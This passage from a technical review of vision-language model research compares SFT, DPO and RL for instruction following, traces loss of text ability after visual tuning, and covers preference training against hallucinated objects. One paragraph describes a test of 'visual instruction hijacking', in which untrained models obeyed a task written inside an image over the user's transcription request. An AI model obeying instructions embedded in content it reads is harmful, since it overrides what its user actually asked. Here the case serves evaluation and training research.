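This produced about 23,000 examples with 3 to 12 constraints each. Most use web photographs, and the rest include screenshots, charts and geometry problems. Because of the 80% threshold, an answer that breaks one of a prompt's five constraints can still become an example for the model to imitate.

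The DPO pairs reuse these answers as the chosen ones. Ding and colleagues generated the rejected answers by giving Qwen2-VL-7B the same image and task without the constraints. For a photograph of Venice, the full request is for a motivational caption that opens with "Inspiration is", contains a metaphor, uses two synonyms for motivation and addresses the reader directly. Without the constraints, the model writes an ordinary caption that would meet them only by chance. Both captions may describe the photograph accurately, so the pair mainly teaches the model to follow instructions.

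The table gives the results from the conference version of the paper. IFEval is a text-only test with requirements that a program can check.

| Model and training | Compose-level | Perception-level | MM-IFEval overall | MIA-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B | 45.9 | 21.0 | 39.7 | 83.3 | 50.7 |
| with SFT | 59.3 | 19.0 | 49.2 | 86.5 | 56.3 |
| with DPO | 58.7 | 21.0 | 49.3 | 90.0 | 69.1 |
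| Qwen2-VL-7B | 42.7 | 40.0 | 42.0 | 80.5 | 47.4 |
| with SFT | 57.0 | 38.0 | 52.3 | 87.7 | 52.6 |
| with DPO | 55.2 | 43.0 | 52.2 | 88.1 | 59.7 |

Either method was enough to lift Qwen2-VL-7B above Qwen2-VL-72B, a model ten times its size, which scored 50.8 on MM-IFEval. GPT-4o scored 64.6.

DPO and SFT perform equally well on MM-IFEval, although Ding and colleagues conclude that DPO significantly surpasses SFT. DPO's clearest advantage is on IFEval, which has no images. They attribute DPO's advantage to the rejected answers, which give the model examples of ignored constraints, and to the penalty for drifting from the reference model. But the two methods also used different batch sizes, and the learning rate was twenty times higher for SFT. A lower learning rate might have made SFT less harmful to general performance. Qwen2-VL-7B's average on eight general benchmarks fell from 72.3 to 70.7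 after SFT, with the largest loss in reading text, and was 72.4 after DPO.

Smaller amounts of data can also raise scores. Qian and colleagues had GPT-4V write 5,000 examples of instructions and answers for 1,000 photographs. One pass of SFT on these examples raised LLaVA-NeXT-13B's score on MIA-Bench from 69.2 to 78.9. Its score for respecting length limits rose from 69.9 to 86.8, but its score for reading text in images fell from 75.8 to 72.7.

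### Constraints that depend on the image

He and colleagues built their training data much as Ding and colleagues did, but with constraints on things such as spatial position, colour, counts and text in the image. Qwen2.5-VL-32B wrote 10,000 answers, which are used for SFT and as the chosen answers for DPO. Some rejected answers come from prompts with constraints removed, and others from images in which an editing tool has hidden or altered the relevant objects.

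| Model and training | VC-IFEval | MM-IFEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.3 | 54.3 | 69.4 |
| with SFT | 63.0 | 55.0 | 69.6 |
| with DPO | 66.1 | 55.8 | 70.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B | 50.1 | 50.2 | 51.8 |
| with SFT | 53.3 | 50.9 | 53.3 |
| with DPO | 60.2 | 52.1 | 54.0 |

DPO clearly outperforms visual instruction tuning on VC-IFEval, with the same learning rate and batch size for both methods. The gains on the other two tests are much smaller.

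Two annotators checked 200 of the preference pairs, and both preferred the chosen answer in 80% of them. The other pairs may give a weak or misleading signal, but DPO still worked. The SFT data had a similar error rate. Annotators accepted 84% of 200 sampled answers, and an answer had to satisfy at least 83% of its constraints to be accepted.

#### How many constraints to remove

Both projects varied how the rejected answers were produced. The first two columns below average MM-IFEval, MIA-Bench and IFEval.

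| Source of the rejected answer | LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B, three tests | Qwen2-VL-7B, three tests | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VC-IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 57.9 | 56.6 | 57.3 |
| A third of the constraints removed | 67.3 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| Two-thirds removed | 68.4 | 65.9 | 67.3 |
| All removed | 69.5 | 66.7 | 68.8 |
| Full prompt, no image | 65.2 | 63.4 | 59.3 |

Removing more constraints raised scores in every column, although in the first two the difference between removing a third and removing all of them is only one or two points. Ding and colleagues made full removal their default, and their main results match the full-removal row, but the supplement to *MM-IFEngine* describes the dataset as using one-third removal.

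They suggest that a wider gap in meaning between the two answers gives DPO a clearer contrast. Mislabelled pairs may also contribute. If a prompt has five constraints and the rejected answer comes from a version with one or two removed, that answer may still satisfy the missing constraints by chance, while the chosen answer may break one of the five.

This result seems to conflict with Qiu and colleagues' finding that models learn more from hard pairs than from easy ones. The reason may be that an answer written without constraints is still what the model would normally write, so DPO corrects something the model actually does. Likewise, the likely but absent objects that Lu and colleagues inserted worked far better than absurd ones.

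Rejected answers written without the image helped least, even on VC-IFEval, which tests use of the image. Using edited images for half of these pairs raised the score only from 59.3 to 60.6. The standard dataset, which combines edited images with removed constraints, produced a score of 66.1, lower than the score from removing all the constraints and leaving the images unedited. The model evidently learned more from answers that ignored a visual constraint than from answers to an edited image.

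### Smaller gains on newer models

Zeng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *VISA*, provide the best test of whether the MM-IFEngine data still helps. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on it with SFT and with DPO, and compared both with training on their own data.

VISA generates data in a loop. An agent built on Qwen3.5-27B looks at an image and picks constraints that suit it, or invents new ones. It writes an instruction and an answer, checks every constraint with a program or a judge, and tries to repair an answer that fails. It then gives the instruction to the smaller model and records which constraints that model breaks, so that later rounds can focus on them. The loop produced about 15,000 examples and expanded the list of constraint types from 76 to 310. The same checks can be used in reinforcement learning, where the reward is the share of constraints that an answer satisfies.

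| Training of Qwen3.5-4B | Compose-level | Perception-level | MM-IFEval overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7 | 55.0 | 60.8 |
| SFT on MM-IFEngine data | 65.7 | 46.0 | 60.8 |
| DPO on MM-IFEngine data | 65.0 | 52.0 | 61.7 |
| SFT on VISA data | 67.2 | 54.0 | 63.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on VISA data | 66.9 | 59.0 | 64.9 |

The MM-IFEngine data had raised Qwen2-VL-7B's score by about 10 points. Here SFT left the overall score unchanged and DPO raised it by 0.9 points. SFT did slightly better than DPO on compose-level questions, but the model answered nine fewer perception-level questions correctly after SFT, compared with three fewer after DPO.

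The gains are probably smaller partly because recent models have less to learn from generated constraints. When VISA tested Qwen3.5-4B on its own accepted examples, the model broke only 5.6% of the constraints. The reference answers may also limit the gains, since a 2024 model wrote them and a 2026 model may already write answers about as good.

How the data was generated also affected the scores. A simplified VISA that generated examples in one pass, without repair or memory, gave an overall score of 60.2 and lowered the perception-level score to 46, just as the MM-IFEngine data did with SFT. Adding repair and memory raised these scores to 63.1 and 51.

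Reinforcement learning on VISA's data scored 3.2 points higher than DPO on MM-IFEngine's data, with the same base model and test. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning is the better method, because the data differed and Zeng and colleagues didn't run DPO on VISA's data. In the only comparison that used the same data for both methods, reinforcement learning scored one point higher than SFT.

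#### Rewards from rules

In *MM-IFEval-Pro*, Xiao, Ni and colleagues (2026) removed the judge from both training and testing. Every constraint in their benchmark has a program that checks it, in Chinese or English. They trained two models with GRPO on 13,547 examples and tested them on 1,279 others.

Qwen3-VL-8B's score on the new test rose from 78.7 to 89.3, and InternVL3.5-8B's rose from 64.6 to 87.6. Part of the test covers "visual instruction hijacking", in which the image contains a written task but the user asks only for a transcription. One image contained a restaurant review with an instruction to classify it as positive, negative or neutral. Before training, both models classified the review as negative. After training, both transcribed the text.

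The training and test sets contain different examples but use the same kinds of constraint and the same checking programs. The large gains therefore show that the models learned to follow these constraints well. On MM-IFEval, the same training raised each model's score by only about 3 points.

#### SFT and DPO side by side

The work of Ding, He and Zeng and their colleagues includes 14 comparisons of SFT and DPO that used the same base model, chosen answers and test. DPO scored higher in 13 of them. Its lead was under one point in six of the 13, and the largest leads, of 7 and 13 points, were on text-only IFEval. The 14 comparisons share models and datasets, so they aren't independent. They support a modest advantage for DPO when the starting model has already had visual instruction tuning, but they don't test whether DPO could replace that tuning.

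### Does a higher score mean better adherence?

A model can satisfy a word limit without using the image. He et al. removed the image from some MM-IFEval questions and found answers that contradicted the picture but still passed. They give examples but no overall rate, so it is unclear how often this happens. Checking answers with a program doesn't solve the problem, because a program that counts sentences can't check whether they are true.

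MM-IFEval's breakdown suggests that most of the improvement is in handling text. Compose-level scores rose by 2 to 14 points in every training run described in this section that has separate figures. SFT lowered perception-level scores in all four runs, by 1 to 9 points, while DPO changed them by −3 to +3 points and reinforcement learning by −1 to +4. With only 100 perception-level questions, a change of two or three points could easily be chance. The gains in format and length are still useful, but they aren't evidence that the model interprets images more accurately.

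In *MMIFEvol*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) score accuracy and instruction following separately. The accuracy score covers only the answer's content, while the following score measures whether it obeys the constraint, regardless of whether the answer is right. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B counted three giraffes instead of seven but answered in the requested form, so it scored 0 for accuracy and 100 for following. The researchers then fine-tuned several models on 52,000 answers from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which improved both scores on this test, following more than accuracy. InternVL3-8B's following score rose from 80.4 to 95.8 and its accuracy from 71.9 to 80.7. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's following score rose from 63.6 to 88.9 and its accuracy from 58.5 to 76.2.

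#### Judges that make mistakes

Most of these scores depend on a judge model. Ding and colleagues compared their judge with people on 162 constraints and found 91% agreement. He and colleagues report 90% agreement for their judge's verdicts on single constraints, but they checked mainly whether the violations it reported were real, so it is unclear how many it missed.

Random mistakes of this size would hide some of the improvement. If a judge gives the wrong verdict on 10% of constraints at random, a model that truly satisfies a share $p$ of them receives a score of

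$$0.9\,p + 0.1\,(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.8\,p$$

so a true gain of 10 points appears as 8. Systematic mistakes are more serious. If the judge favours a certain style and training teaches the model that style, the score can rise with no improvement in adherence.

Qian and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o favoured its own answers by replacing it with Claude 3 Opus as the judge. GPT-4o still scored higher than Claude, 89.8 against 85.9, so its lead didn't come only from marking its own work. They also tried four versions of GPT-4o as judges. The ranking of eight models was almost the same each time, but the scores varied a good deal, with GPT-4o receiving 91.0 from one version and 81.4 from the smaller GPT-4o mini.

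#### Meeting every requirement at once

The percentage of constraints a model satisfies can overstate how well it serves a user who needs all of them met. In *VCIFBench*, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 306 instructions about short videos, most with four to seven constraints. The model satisfied 87% of the constraints, but it satisfied every constraint in only 52% of the instructions. This is close to what independent errors would produce, since the chance of satisfying five constraints at 87% each is $0.87^5 \approx 0.50$.

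A small gain per constraint can produce a larger gain in whole instructions followed, because an instruction counts only if every constraint is met. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B with DPO on only 540 instructions, each paired with two rejected answers, one that ignored the constraints and one written to break a particular constraint. The share of constraints satisfied rose from 74.9% to 78.6%, and the share of whole instructions followed rose from 27.1% to 33.0%. For MiniCPM-o-4.5, another small open model, the gains were 3.8 and 7.5 percentage points. Even after training, both models failed to follow about two-thirds of the instructions in full.

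### Which gains carry over to other tests?

Training and test data from the same pipeline share constraint types, phrasing and often a judge, so tests from other groups better measure what the model has learned. The table shows gains in points.

| Training | Model | Project's own test | Tests built by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-IFEngine, DPO | LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B | 9.6 | MIA-Bench 6.7, IFEval 18.4 |
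| MM-IFEngine, DPO | Qwen2-VL-7B | 10.2 | MIA-Bench 7.6, IFEval 12.3 |
| VC-IFEval's training data, DPO | LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B | 10.1 | MM-IFEval 1.9, IFEval 2.2 |
| VC-IFEval's training data, DPO | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.8 | MM-IFEval 1.5, IFEval 0.7 |
| VCIFBench, DPO | Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.9 | MM-IFEval 1.6 |
| VCIFBench, DPO | MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 7.5 | MM-IFEval 2.2 |
| MM-IFEval-Pro, GRPO | Qwen3-VL-8B | 10.6 | MM-IFEval 3.1, MIA-Bench 1.6, IFEval 2.8 |
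| MM-IFEval-Pro, GRPO | InternVL3.5-8B | 22.9 | MM-IFEval 3.0, MIA-Bench 2.4, IFEval 6.3 |

The MM-IFEngine data transferred best, at least to the older models. When He and colleagues used it on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it also raised the VC-IFEval score, by 2.8 points with SFT and 3.9 with DPO. The MMIFEvol data transferred fairly well with SFT alone, adding 7 to 9 points on MIA-Bench and 3 to 5 on MM-IFEval across three models. In the other projects, a gain of 6 to 23 points on the project's own benchmark usually shrank to 1 to 3 points on other benchmarks. The VCIFBench result is a harder test of transfer because the training used videos and MM-IFEval uses still images.

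Scores from different papers can't be compared directly, even on the same test. Before any extra training, LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B scored 39.7 on MM-IFEval in Ding and colleagues' experiments and 50.2 in He and colleagues'. The second score is higher than the one Ding and colleagues reported for the model after DPO. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 42.5 in the MMIFEvol experiments and 54.3 in He and colleagues'. Differences in judge, prompt or settings could produce these gaps, which are as large as the biggest gains from training.

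Xu et al. and Xiao et al. each trained Qwen3-VL-8B and tested it on MM-IFEval. DPO on 540 instructions added 1.6 points, and GRPO on 13,547 examples added 3.1. But before this training, the model scored 68.2 in one set of experiments and 58.7 in the other, so the two gains don't show which method works better.

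## Can visual instruction tuning weaken instruction following?

The language model in a VLM can usually follow written instructions before it is connected to an image encoder, and visual instruction tuning can weaken that ability. The loss is greatest for instructions about the exact form of an answer, though its size varies a lot between models.

### A test with odd labels

In *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025) measured how much visual instruction tuning weakens instruction following and looked for the cause in the training data. They kept LLaVA-1.5's encoder and connector but replaced its language model with either Llama 2-Chat 7B or Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

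Their test uses verbalizer manipulation, a method from text-only research that changes the words a model must use as labels. For film reviews, the instruction sets one of these schemes:

| Labels | Required answer for a positive review | Required answer for a negative review |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | positive | negative |
| Neutral | foo | bar |
| Reversed | negative | positive |

A model can answer correctly with natural labels by relying on the words' usual meanings, so reversing the labels tests whether it follows the instruction instead. Shiono and colleagues built 89,160 questions of this kind from nine text datasets, each with two possible labels.

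They scored answers by word overlap. Precision is the share of the model's words that belong to the required label, recall is the share of the label's words that the model produced, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If the required answer is "positive" and the model writes "the movie review is positive", the scoring ignores "the", which leaves four words, one of them correct. Precision is 1/4, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.4. High recall with low F1 therefore usually means that the model chose the right label but added unrequested words. The measure isn't perfect, since "positive or negative" would get an F1 of 0.5 without choosing a label.

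### Format requests in the training data

To test whether format instructions in the training data matter, Shiono and colleagues had GPT-4V caption 5,000 COCO images. GPT-4 then wrote a question about each caption and two answers, one that obeyed a format instruction from IFEval and one that ignored it. This produced two training sets with the same images, one with format instructions and one without. They made two more sets by replacing the images with their captions, and trained the language models alone on those. In a manual check of 100 examples with format instructions, 95% were consistent with the image and 83% obeyed the instruction.

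With Llama 2, F1 fell below the original language model's score after every kind of fine-tuning except text-only training with format instructions. LLaVA's generated data, which contains no format instructions, caused a marked drop. Models trained with format instructions outscored those trained without them, whether the training used images or captions. Fine-tuning on free-form answers is therefore enough to weaken instruction following, even without images.

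In one question, the models had to output only "positive" or "negative" for a review praising a cast's "tremendous energy". The original Llama 2 wrote "positive", as did both models trained with format instructions, but the model trained on LLaVA's data wrote "The sentiment of the movie review is positive". This is expected, because minimising the training loss raises the probability of the reference answers' form as well as their content.

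Shiono and colleagues then added their 5,000 format examples to LLaVA's data. The examples made up about 3% of the mixture, and F1 rose with both language models. LLaVA-Bench is the varied set of 24 images that Liu and colleagues used to test the first LLaVA.

| Language model | Training data | Recall | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | LLaVA's data | 49.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | with format examples | 59.8% | 49.4% |
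| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | LLaVA's data | 66.9% | 45.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | with format examples | 67.4% | 49.0% |

With Llama 3.1, recall hardly changed, so the gain in F1 came mainly from dropping surplus words. Llama 2's recall of 49.9% means that the required label was missing about half the time, so wordiness wasn't its only problem. The format examples seem to have also helped it use the right label. LLaVA-Bench shows no large loss of visual ability, but it has only 60 questions and couldn't detect a small one.

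These results are weak evidence about instructions that depend on an image, because every test question was text. In the study's first version, published in Japanese as *大規模視覚言語モデルに関する指示追従能力の検証* (2024), the VLMs received a blank white image with each question and could write at most 15 tokens. The comparison between image and text training also isn't robust, because its result differs between the two versions. In 2024, the only model that mostly matched the original Llama 2 was the VLM trained with format instructions, not the text-only model. Both language models are now old, and choosing a label is a narrow test of following instructions. LLaVA-1.5's full training mixture also contains many format requests, unlike the generated data that Shiono and colleagues used.

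### Forgetting beyond format

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when training on a new task damages an ability the model already had. Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2023) described it in VLMs in an early paper, *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*, though they studied image classification rather than text. Most of the VLMs they tested classified images less accurately than their own vision encoders. Some errors were failures to follow instructions. When told to name a single object from a list, one model recited most of the list.

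Zhai and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaVA on one classification dataset at a time. Early training improved accuracy on other datasets, but further training reduced it, and the model began to give answers from its training set regardless of the question. The encoder was frozen throughout, so the decline came from changes to the connector or the language model.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024) studied text ability more closely in *Wings*. They trained a VLM from the language model Qwen1.5-7B on the same instruction data as LLaVA-1.5, then tested it without images. Scores fell on 12 of 16 text datasets. Accuracy dropped from 60.9% to 51.2% on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and from 71.1% to 57.7% on RACE-High, a reading comprehension test. Text-only conversation made up 6% of the training data, which evidently wasn't enough to prevent the loss.

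The effect depends heavily on the starting model. In *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning*, Ratzlaff, Luo and colleagues (2024) found that LLaVA-1.6 built on Mistral scored below Mistral on seven of eight text tests, while versions built on Vicuna mostly matched or beat Vicuna. Every version got worse at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and better at CommonsenseQA. Many of the newly correct commonsense answers concerned things a picture could show, such as where cars travel at high speed. The Vicuna result is disputed, since *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) reports that LLaVA did consistently worse than Vicuna on MMLU and a set of science questions.

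### How much do current models lose?

The best recent measurements come from Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*. They extracted the language models from six released VLMs and ran each one, along with a text-only model from the same family, on IFEval's 541 prompts. A prompt is "lost" if only the text-only model passed it, and "gained" if only the VLM's language model did.

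| VLM | Text-only model | Lost | Gained | Net loss, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-8B | 43 | 33 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | Qwen3-8B | 56 | 27 | 5.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 83 | 40 | 7.9 |
| InternVL3 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 96 | 48 | 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 91 | 39 | 9.6 |
| Molmo2-O | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 126 | 25 | 18.7 |

In typical failures, a model wrote less than the 1,200 words requested for an essay, or cut the required phrase "My answer is maybe" to "My answer". The models retained much more of their performance on knowledge tests. These results on newer VLMs, from 2024 and 2025, fit Shiono and colleagues' finding that the ability to follow format instructions is especially fragile.

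The text-only models aren't always the exact starting points of the VLMs, so some of each gap may come from other differences in training. Choi and colleagues therefore added two controls. After further text-only training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept its IFEval score and gained 5.5 points on GSM8K, whereas Qwen2.5-VL lost 14.3 points on GSM8K. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model, once on images and once on text. Training on text alone lowered its IFEval score by about 5 points. Further training of any kind can therefore do some harm, but the comparison of released models suggests that visual training does more.

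#### Attention sinks

Choi and colleagues trace the differences between models to attention. At each step, a language model divides its attention among the preceding positions, and many of its attention heads send most of it to one early position, called a sink. The sink absorbs attention that would otherwise land on irrelevant words. Their hypothesis is that visual training disturbs the sink, after which the model tracks exact wording less reliably. They measure its strength before any visual training as

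$$S = \text{median}\,\log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

where $a$ is the share of attention that goes to the sink, and the median covers heads, prompts and roughly the last ten layers. Qwen3-8B has an $S$ of 2.36, which corresponds to a share of about 91%. The share is about 76% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 56% for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Across the six pairs, a weaker sink went with a larger loss on IFEval, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The correlation was 0.88 across a larger set of 17 pairs.

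The measure looks useful for choosing a language model, but the evidence that a weakening sink causes the IFEval loss is less convincing. In the 3-billion-parameter run, most of the loss came within the first 1,000 steps, before the sink weakened, and the score then partly recovered while the sink kept weakening. Qwen3 also differs from Qwen2.5 in much besides its sink, including its training data. Unlike Qwen2.5, it separately rescales the vectors that determine each head's attention, which should limit how far training can shift the sink. Adding this rescaling to a finished Qwen2.5 model before visual training made the IFEval loss worse, with a score of 11 at the first check, down from 59.9.

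### Remedies and what they cost

#### More text in the mixture

The most common remedy is to add text-only examples, but this leaves less of the training budget for images and often recovers only part of the loss. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) trained VLMs for Basque and found that a mixture with 17% text-only data reduced the loss in Basque text ability, though a considerable gap with the original language model remained. The extra text also improved answers about images in Basque, so adding text doesn't always weaken performance on images.

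The share of text-only examples can't be the whole explanation. Half of Qwen2.5-VL's fine-tuning examples contain no image, compared with a third of Qwen3-VL's, yet Qwen2.5-VL has the larger gap on IFEval. In Shiono and colleagues' experiment, a few thousand examples with explicit format requests had a clear effect, which suggests that the kind of example matters too.

Developers can also use the original language model as a teacher. *LinguDistill* (2026) trains the VLM to match the original model's predictions, but only on language-heavy data, so that the teacher doesn't interfere with reading documents. This recovered the lost text performance while keeping visual performance close to that of standard fine-tuning. The finished model is no larger, but developers also have to run the teacher during training.

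#### Separate parameters for images

Freezing the language model would preserve its text ability exactly, but it limits how well the model can learn to use images. LoRA is a compromise that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. Wings instead adds two small modules beside the attention in every layer, one for image tokens and one for text, and a router that sets how much each contributes. Zhang and colleagues designed it after comparing more than 100 VLMs. They found that attention to the text before an image and attention to the text after it rose and fell together across the layers in models that kept their text ability, but diverged in models that lost it.

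The table compares these options for Qwen1.5-7B. MMBench and ScienceQA test questions about images.

| Training and encoder | MMLU | RACE-High | MMBench | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No visual training | 60.9 | 71.1 | – | – |
| Full fine-tuning, CLIP | 50.8 | 59.2 | 66.1 | 74.3 |
| LoRA, CLIP | 59.7 | 65.7 | 62.8 | 69.1 |
| Full fine-tuning, SigLIP | 51.2 | 57.7 | 70.9 | 74.9 |
| Wings, SigLIP | 60.5 | 69.6 | 70.5 | 78.8 |

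LoRA preserved most of the text ability but lowered scores on images by three to five points. Wings avoided most of that trade-off, but its extra modules have to stay in the finished model. Wings recovered little of the loss in mathematics, scoring 52.1% on GSM8K against 56.8% for the original language model. Part of its success may come from a very low learning rate for the language model. Zhang and colleagues found that such a rate protects text ability by itself but weakens answers about images.

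LoRA doesn't guarantee protection either. In *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, Colasurdo (2026) applied it to Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates both text and images. One round of training left general text ability intact, but three rounds in a row made perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, 10 to 100 times higher. Cutting the learning rate to a fifth didn't prevent this. When only one type of output was being trained, penalising changes in the other did protect the untrained abilities.

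#### Merging the weights

Merging needs no further training. It averages the VLM's language weights with those of the original language model:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = w\,\theta_{\text{original}} + (1-w)\,\theta_{\text{VLM}}$$

Ratzlaff and colleagues used a variant that merges only the weights that had changed most. For LLaVA-1.6 with Mistral, they got these scores:

| Weight on the original, $w$ | GSM8K | GQA | VizWiz |
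|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.8 | 55.1 | 51.3 |
| 0.05 | 40.0 | 62.7 | 63.9 |
| 0.1 | 43.1 | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| 0.5 | 40.8 | 14.1 | 13.4 |

A small share of the original weights restored the mathematics score and even improved results on two sets of questions about images, but a half share nearly destroyed the model's ability to answer those questions. A 5% change in the weights seems unlikely to improve perception this much. A more plausible explanation is that the model better followed the short answer format these tests expect, though Ratzlaff and colleagues didn't test this.

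Yu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Locate-then-Merge*, report similar results for Llama 3. Visual tuning lowered its average on seven text tests from 62.9% to 57.1%. Plain averaging raised this to 61.4% and lowered the visual average only from 64.8% to 63.9%. Their method, which keeps the neurons that changed most because these probably hold the new visual skills, reached 61.9% on text with the same visual score. Ratzlaff and colleagues had assumed the opposite, that the largest changes mark damaged language ability. Since plain averaging does almost as well as the more selective method, these results don't settle where either ability is stored.

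Choi and colleagues tried seven merging settings on Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. None restored the more vulnerable model's lost instruction-following performance on IFEval, and most made it substantially worse. Exact formatting may be harder to restore than general knowledge or arithmetic, or averaging may work best when the VLM descends directly from the model it is merged with, as in the LLaVA experiments.

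#### Recovering a habit or relearning a skill

Some forgetting is easier to reverse than it appears from the scores. In *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025), models that had just learned to count objects gave a count when asked for a description, but they still named the right objects. After training on a more varied set of medical questions, they could write captions again. The narrow training had changed the kind of answer the models were most likely to give, much as LLaVA's data taught Llama 2 to answer in full sentences.

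Training on images from the start may avoid much of the problem. *More Than Seeing* (2026) compares models pretrained on both text and images with matched models whose training data had the visual content removed. The two groups had nearly the same average scores on 15 text benchmarks at every model size. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) also found that adding visual data to a fixed amount of text barely changed how well a model predicts text. These comparisons cover pretraining and don't test whether the models would still follow exact format requests after instruction tuning.

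## Does preference training reduce invented image content?

Preference training greatly reduces the number of absent objects that VLMs mention in image descriptions. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, several methods cut the share of descriptions with an invented object from about half to under a tenth. But the trained models also tend to name fewer of the objects that are there, and errors overall fall much less than errors about common objects.

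### Why instruction-tuned models invent things

Liu and colleagues' work on image resolution suggested that a model can learn to state details it can't see. Sun and colleagues add that whoever writes the training answers doesn't know what the model perceives, so training it to imitate those answers teaches it to guess.

Some training answers are also wrong, including some that GPT-4 wrote for LLaVA without access to the images. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) point out in *RLHF-V* that random cropping, which developers often use to vary training images, can make an answer wrong by removing an object it mentions. When the team put cropping back into their own training, the share of answers with a hallucination rose from 55.5% to 59.6%, an increase of about six answers in a test of 146.

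Models also learn which objects usually occur together. Yu and colleagues took the ten most common objects in living rooms, such as couches and remotes, and measured how often LLaVA-1.5 invented them. The rate was 25.2% across all test images and 41.8% in images of living rooms. *VIGC* (2023) adds that as a description gets longer, a model relies more on its own earlier words and less on the image.

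### The first attempts

LLaVA-RLHF, by Sun and colleagues, was the first VLM trained with RLHF. Its reward model started as a copy of a VLM that hallucinated, so it often missed hallucinations in the answers it scored. Sun and colleagues therefore gave the reward model extra facts about each image, either five human-written captions or an annotator's explanation of the correct answer. They also penalised long answers, and wrong answers to questions with a known solution. The training used 10,000 human comparisons and about 72,000 prompts for PPO.

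| 7B model | MMHal-Bench, 0 to 6 | POPE | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on LLaVA's data | 1.3 | 76.0 | 81.0 |
| Fine-tuned with 122,000 human-annotated examples added | 1.8 | 82.7 | 86.3 |
| then RLHF | 1.8 | 82.7 | 93.4 |
| then RLHF with extra facts | 2.1 | 81.5 | 94.1 |

Ordinary RLHF raised the answers' GPT-4-judged scores on LLaVA-Bench but did not improve the hallucination score. Adding the extra facts improved the hallucination score, but better fine-tuning data had improved it more. When asked about the rider of the parked motorcycle, the final model answered that the picture showed only a parked motorcycle, then added that the rider could be a man or a woman.

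RLHF-V replaced rankings with corrections. Annotators rewrote the false segments in 1,400 answers from Muffin, a 13-billion-parameter VLM. An answer had 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments on average. Objects made up 41% of the corrections, positions 20%, numbers 17% and attributes 10%. Training used a version of DPO that gives the corrected tokens, $y_c$, more weight than the unchanged ones, $y_u$:

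$$\log \pi(y) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i \in y_u} \log p(y_i) + \gamma \sum_{i \in y_c} \log p(y_i)\Big], \qquad N = |y_u| + \gamma|y_c|$$

With $\gamma = 5$, a corrected word counts as much as five unchanged ones. Training took less than an hour on eight A100 GPUs. On Object HalBench, the share of replies containing an invented object fell from 50.5% to 12.2%.

Human raters also checked 146 answers for several kinds of error. The figures are the percentage of answers with each kind.

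| Training of Muffin | Objects | Positions | Numbers | Any hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 74.7 |
| Fine-tuning on VQAv2 | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning, then plain DPO on the corrections | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 57.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then weighted DPO | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 55.5 |

Half of the overall improvement came from fine-tuning on VQAv2, a set of questions with short human answers, before any preference training. Fine-tuning helped with numbers, while all of the improvement on objects and positions came from the corrections. Giving corrected words extra weight made little difference overall.

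Corrections reduce hallucination more per example than rankings do. Yu and colleagues found that 200 corrections reduced it about as much as 2,200 of LLaVA-RLHF's rankings. But when they trained the original LLaVA on corrections of Muffin's answers, its hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms. A correction is probably most useful to the model that made the mistake.

### Checking one claim at a time

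Human corrections are slow to collect, and open models are poor judges of whole answers. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses an open VLM to judge individual claims instead. The model being trained writes several answers to the same prompt, and a language model splits each answer into separate claims. The open VLM then checks each claim by answering a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?" In each pair of answers, the one with fewer rejected claims becomes the chosen answer. Both answers come from the same model, so they differ little in style, and a filter keeps the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers within a word of each other.

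Human raters agreed with 96.7% of the pairs made this way, compared with 66.7% when the same judge rated whole answers. After several rounds of DPO, with new pairs each time, 10.5% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's replies on Object HalBench contained an invented object, down from 54.5%. The rate for the judge, LLaVA-NeXT 34B, was 12.6%. The method also worked when a 12B model judged its own answers, reducing its rate from 19.4% to 4.5%.

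### Provoking hallucinations on purpose

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HII-DPO*, look for images that reliably make a model hallucinate:

1. An object detector finds an object, such as the sink in a bathroom, and the researchers mask it. They repeat this until the detector no longer finds it.
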